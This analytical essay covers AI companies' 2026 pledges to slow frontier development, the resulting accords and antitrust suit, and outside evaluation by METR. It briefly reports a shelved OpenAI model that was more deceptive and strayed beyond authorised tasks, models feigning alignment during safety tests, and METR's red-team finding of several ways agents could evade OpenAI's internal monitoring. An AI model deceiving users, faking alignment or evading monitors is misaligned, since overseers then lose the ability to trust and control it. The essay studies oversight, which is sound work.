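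*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Some promised more than others. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company would also give evaluators employee-like access, in a post that NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reproduces. He also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

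Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back what they had developed. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction and said the details needed work.

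These were separate public statements. Their promises about who could watch development were firmer than any about its speed.

Even so, four subscribers to the companies' products sued on 18 September, arguing that the statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

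Holland & Knight is more cautious, warning that a safety rationale is unlikely to save an agreement if a court decides that competitors have simply agreed to limit output. A court would treat companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. Under American law, the easiest promises for developers to make are therefore the ones from which rivals learn least about their speed.

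On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team test that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the arrangement. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

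Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or agreed way of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had disagreed with the call for a slowdown, could sign without contradicting himself.

### What the companies gave up

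Restraint works as a costly signal among developers only if careless developers that want to look careful are less willing to show it than careful ones. The companies' actions since July differ considerably in how well they meet this condition.

| Act | What the company gave up | What rivals could see | Could a careless company copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a slower pace | Almost nothing | The statement | Very easily |
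| OpenAI's pause in some training after July | Research time | Little, without access to its records | It could claim to have paused |
| OpenAI's delayed listing | Earlier access to investors' money | The delay, but not the reason | Yes, if it expected a poor price |
| OpenAI's shelved model | Some sales | That no release took place | Yes, if customers would have disliked the model |
| Anthropic's admission of outside evaluators | Some control over what others learn | The evaluators' reports, with gaps | Only by limiting the access or choosing a friendly evaluator |

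OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

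The developer held the model back rather than only promising restraint. But a model that deceives its users and strays from its instructions is also a poor product, so a careless company might have shelved it too. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 90 per cent of careful developers and 60 per cent of careless ones would hold back such a model. An observer who sees a developer do so should then raise their estimate that it is careful from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. If customers would never have noticed the fault, and only 10 per cent of careless developers would have held the model back, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent. Restraint is therefore most convincing when outsiders would not have known about the fault, but the developer then has to reveal it to get any credit.

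The delay was also short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* (2026).

Musk's distinction between research and release points to a larger weakness in withholding releases as a sign of restraint. A developer can keep a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. Rivals who see no releases cannot rule this out, and they may fear a developer that sells little but makes fast research progress more than one that sells all its models. OpenAI's pause in training after the July attack limited research directly, but hardly anyone outside the company could observe it.

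Admitting outside evaluators was harder to fake, though how much harder depends on the evaluators' rights. In October Anthropic gave company computers, office space and access to internal systems to six people from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models. It withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, although it can require narrowly defined redactions.

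Anthropic has also created two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. A careless company could accept evaluators on those terms, because it could withhold approval from a bad report. Reuters had earlier found that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and experts worry about the companies choosing their own reviewers.

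### Evidence that would help a rival

METR had begun a separate study of Anthropic before its staff moved in. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, its researchers analysed internal data and interviewed employees to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

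METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were cut because they were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

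McCandlish has a point, which is stronger when there are several rivals. Suppose the full evidence would save any developer that read it two months of work, and would persuade one cautious rival, with probability *q*, to slow down by six months. If that rival is the only reader, publishing slows the competition on average when 6*q* is greater than 2, so *q* must be above one third. A second reader that will never slow down raises the loss to four months, and *q* must then be above two thirds. With two such readers the loss is six months, so publishing cannot slow the competition on average even if *q* is 1. Evidence that a company publishes to reassure one rival reaches all of them, though two rivals could exchange evidence in confidence.

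But a company with something to hide would give the same reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing page would have sped up a rival's research, embarrassed Anthropic or merely cost it some business.

An evaluator partly solves this by reading the evidence and publishing only a conclusion, so rivals learn the result but not the method. Rivals then have to trust the evaluator, and METR has given them some reason to do so. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November it judged that Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though the companies do give it access and free use of their models.

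The August report also shows that an evaluator can catch a public statement that is true but misleading. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report's public and private versions, neither of which was false. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

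The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Five days later, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

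The assessment is hard to interpret as a signal to rivals. Two months after its chief executive called for a slowdown, Anthropic allowed an outsider to report that it was speeding up. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have refused, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. Whatever its motive, other developers now know that Anthropic has been speeding up even though it is asking them to slow down.

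### What outsiders could check

Computing power is an obvious thing to measure, since chips are physical and use a lot of electricity. But METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so an inspector who measured only that growth would have noticed nothing unusual.

Suppose the computing power a company uses for training doubles every year, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for a sixfold improvement overall. If AI then doubles the pace at which methods improve, each unit becomes nine times as effective after a year and the overall improvement is eighteenfold, but the inspector sees computing power double in both cases.

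Amodei's third possible limit, on using AI to improve AI, is therefore the most important here and also the hardest to observe. From outside a data centre, agents doing research may look much like agents serving customers. Someone inside can ask the staff, as METR did. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR had warned in its May review that people answer such questions unreliably.

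Training runs are easier to check from inside a company. METR identified three unreleased models, one that had finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. An evaluator with that kind of access could enforce a limit on the number or size of runs. Amodei's idea of pacing allows training to continue, so finishing another model at about the time of his essay did not break any promise. But it shows that evaluators need a rule precise enough for them to identify a violation. They would also struggle to judge a run's purpose if they could not see the model's design.

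Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but such tests can badly understate what its developer has internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with a single jump followed by steady progress. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the internal models. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model may pretend to be aligned during safety tests. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company wants evaluators with enough experience to notice when this happens.

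Evaluators can also find out whether safeguards exist at all. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes three weeks that two researchers spent testing how OpenAI monitors the agents it uses internally. They found several ways for an agent to escape notice. They also found that, when their tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

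That is a gain, and rivals could verify it without learning how to build a better model. But inspecting a company, like counting a state's missiles, cannot show how it would act if a competitor pulled ahead.

### Companies and countries

Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, identifies two races, one among about five American companies and one between the United States and China. Each race limits what anyone can do about the other.

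Suppose a company is one month ahead of its American rivals and six months ahead of Chinese ones. If it alone halves its speed, the other American companies catch up in two months. If all the American companies halve their speed together, Chinese companies catch up in a year. An agreement among the American companies therefore gives each of them much more time than slowing down alone, but their joint lead over China still limits how long they can go slower.

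During that year at half speed, the American companies make the progress they would otherwise have made in six months, so they delay dangerous systems by only six months. If Chinese developers keep going at full speed, the Americans cannot delay these systems by more than their lead without falling behind, whatever speed they choose. Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two". In this example, a one-year delay would require Chinese developers to slow down to three quarters of their speed while the Americans went at half.

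This helps explain why Amodei combines pacing with export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. A longer lead allows a longer delay. But the Chinese government is unlikely to see a plan to slow its own industry as a safety measure, so this is a security dilemma even if Amodei's motives are what he says they are. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the state newspaper China Daily objected that a global framework without China "is not quite global", and compared the proposal to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. Export controls allow more time for the second of Amodei's steps but make the third less likely to succeed.

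Rivalry with China also makes it harder for American companies to agree among themselves. They may need a waiver or a law to do so, and an administration that fears falling behind has little reason to support either. Trump dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity as a "HOAX". In turn, an American promise to China would mean little unless it bound American companies, and the White House accord binds none of them.

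Some steps avoid the difficulty because they slow nobody down. In September the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praises in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay, written in November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and provide for pacing. Such a law would deal with the antitrust problem and stop American companies from undercutting one another, but it would not directly restrain Chinese companies.

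### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Other governments have tried to bring in more countries. On 9 November six governments, including those of France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes the call's terms. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

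| | White House accord | Paris Call | Manchester Compact (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | The US president and six companies | Six countries and ten companies | None yet |
| **Notable absences** | Microsoft, all other governments | United States, China, Google, Meta | Not yet known |
| **Terms** | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use |
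| **Means of checking** | An outside auditor for each company, with no common method | Outside testing, with no common limits on risk | Independent checks, still to be defined |

OpenAI and Anthropic joined both existing agreements. Google and Meta joined only the first, and Microsoft only the second. A company that wanted to look responsible could have signed either without changing its plans much, so signing is weak evidence that a company is careful. The words "where appropriate" let a signatory to the Paris Call avoid outside testing when it would be most awkward.

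The promise to share alerts is more useful because a warning about a dangerous kind of failure helps every developer avoid it, and the warning can leave out anything that would help a rival build a stronger model. But a company that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may have hidden them, and only someone with access to its records could tell which.

Burnham's proposal could eventually include the right countries, since the United States and China both belong to the G20. Getting them to agree will probably mean weaker terms. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office sets out the principle that humans must always remain in control of AI. Almost any government could accept that principle without agreeing on what counts as losing control or who should inspect whom.

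Britain could show how serious it is about restraint by first passing binding rules for companies at home. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain then avoids acting alone, but other governments have only its word that it is serious.

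### Whether a partial agreement can grow

Several companies may each be willing to slow down if enough others do. Suppose there are five. Company A will slow down whatever the others do, B if at least one other does, C if at least two do, D if at least three do, and E never will. A slows down first, then B, C and D follow in turn. If B instead needed to see two others slow down, nobody would follow A, so a small change in one company's threshold would cut the number slowing down from four to one.

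Outside evaluation has spread in something like the first way. Anthropic promised it, OpenAI followed the same day, and 17 days later six companies had agreed in principle to outside audits. They had some prior experience, since METR had already run trial risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well. Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He is not neutral, but the mechanism is plausible for any practice that attracts staff or customers.

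Slowing down is less likely to win over customers, because it gives competitors a chance to win them first. Developers have shown little sign of slowing down so far. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The research group Epoch AI found the two roughly tied in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Race models suggest that rivals this close are under the most pressure to cut precautions. The audits also became vaguer as they spread, starting with a team that had the same access as an employee and ending with an auditor whose powers had not been agreed.

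Developers that don't take part are a greater danger to a slowdown than to an agreement on audits. A careless developer outside an AI agreement could harm all the members, as a well-armed state outside a disarmament pact could. If that developer caught up, though, the members could publish the safety methods they had worked out in the meantime, whereas disarmed states have nothing comparable to give an armed one. The outsider might use these methods, especially if they made its products more reliable.

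The effect of an outsider staying out of the agreement also depends on how far behind it is. One that is two years behind could stay out for some time without much effect, while one three months behind would catch up in six months with members going at half speed. Members could agree to slow down only while no outsider was within a set distance of them. To apply this rule, they would need to know what outsiders had built, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the models a company sells can be a poor guide to what it has built.
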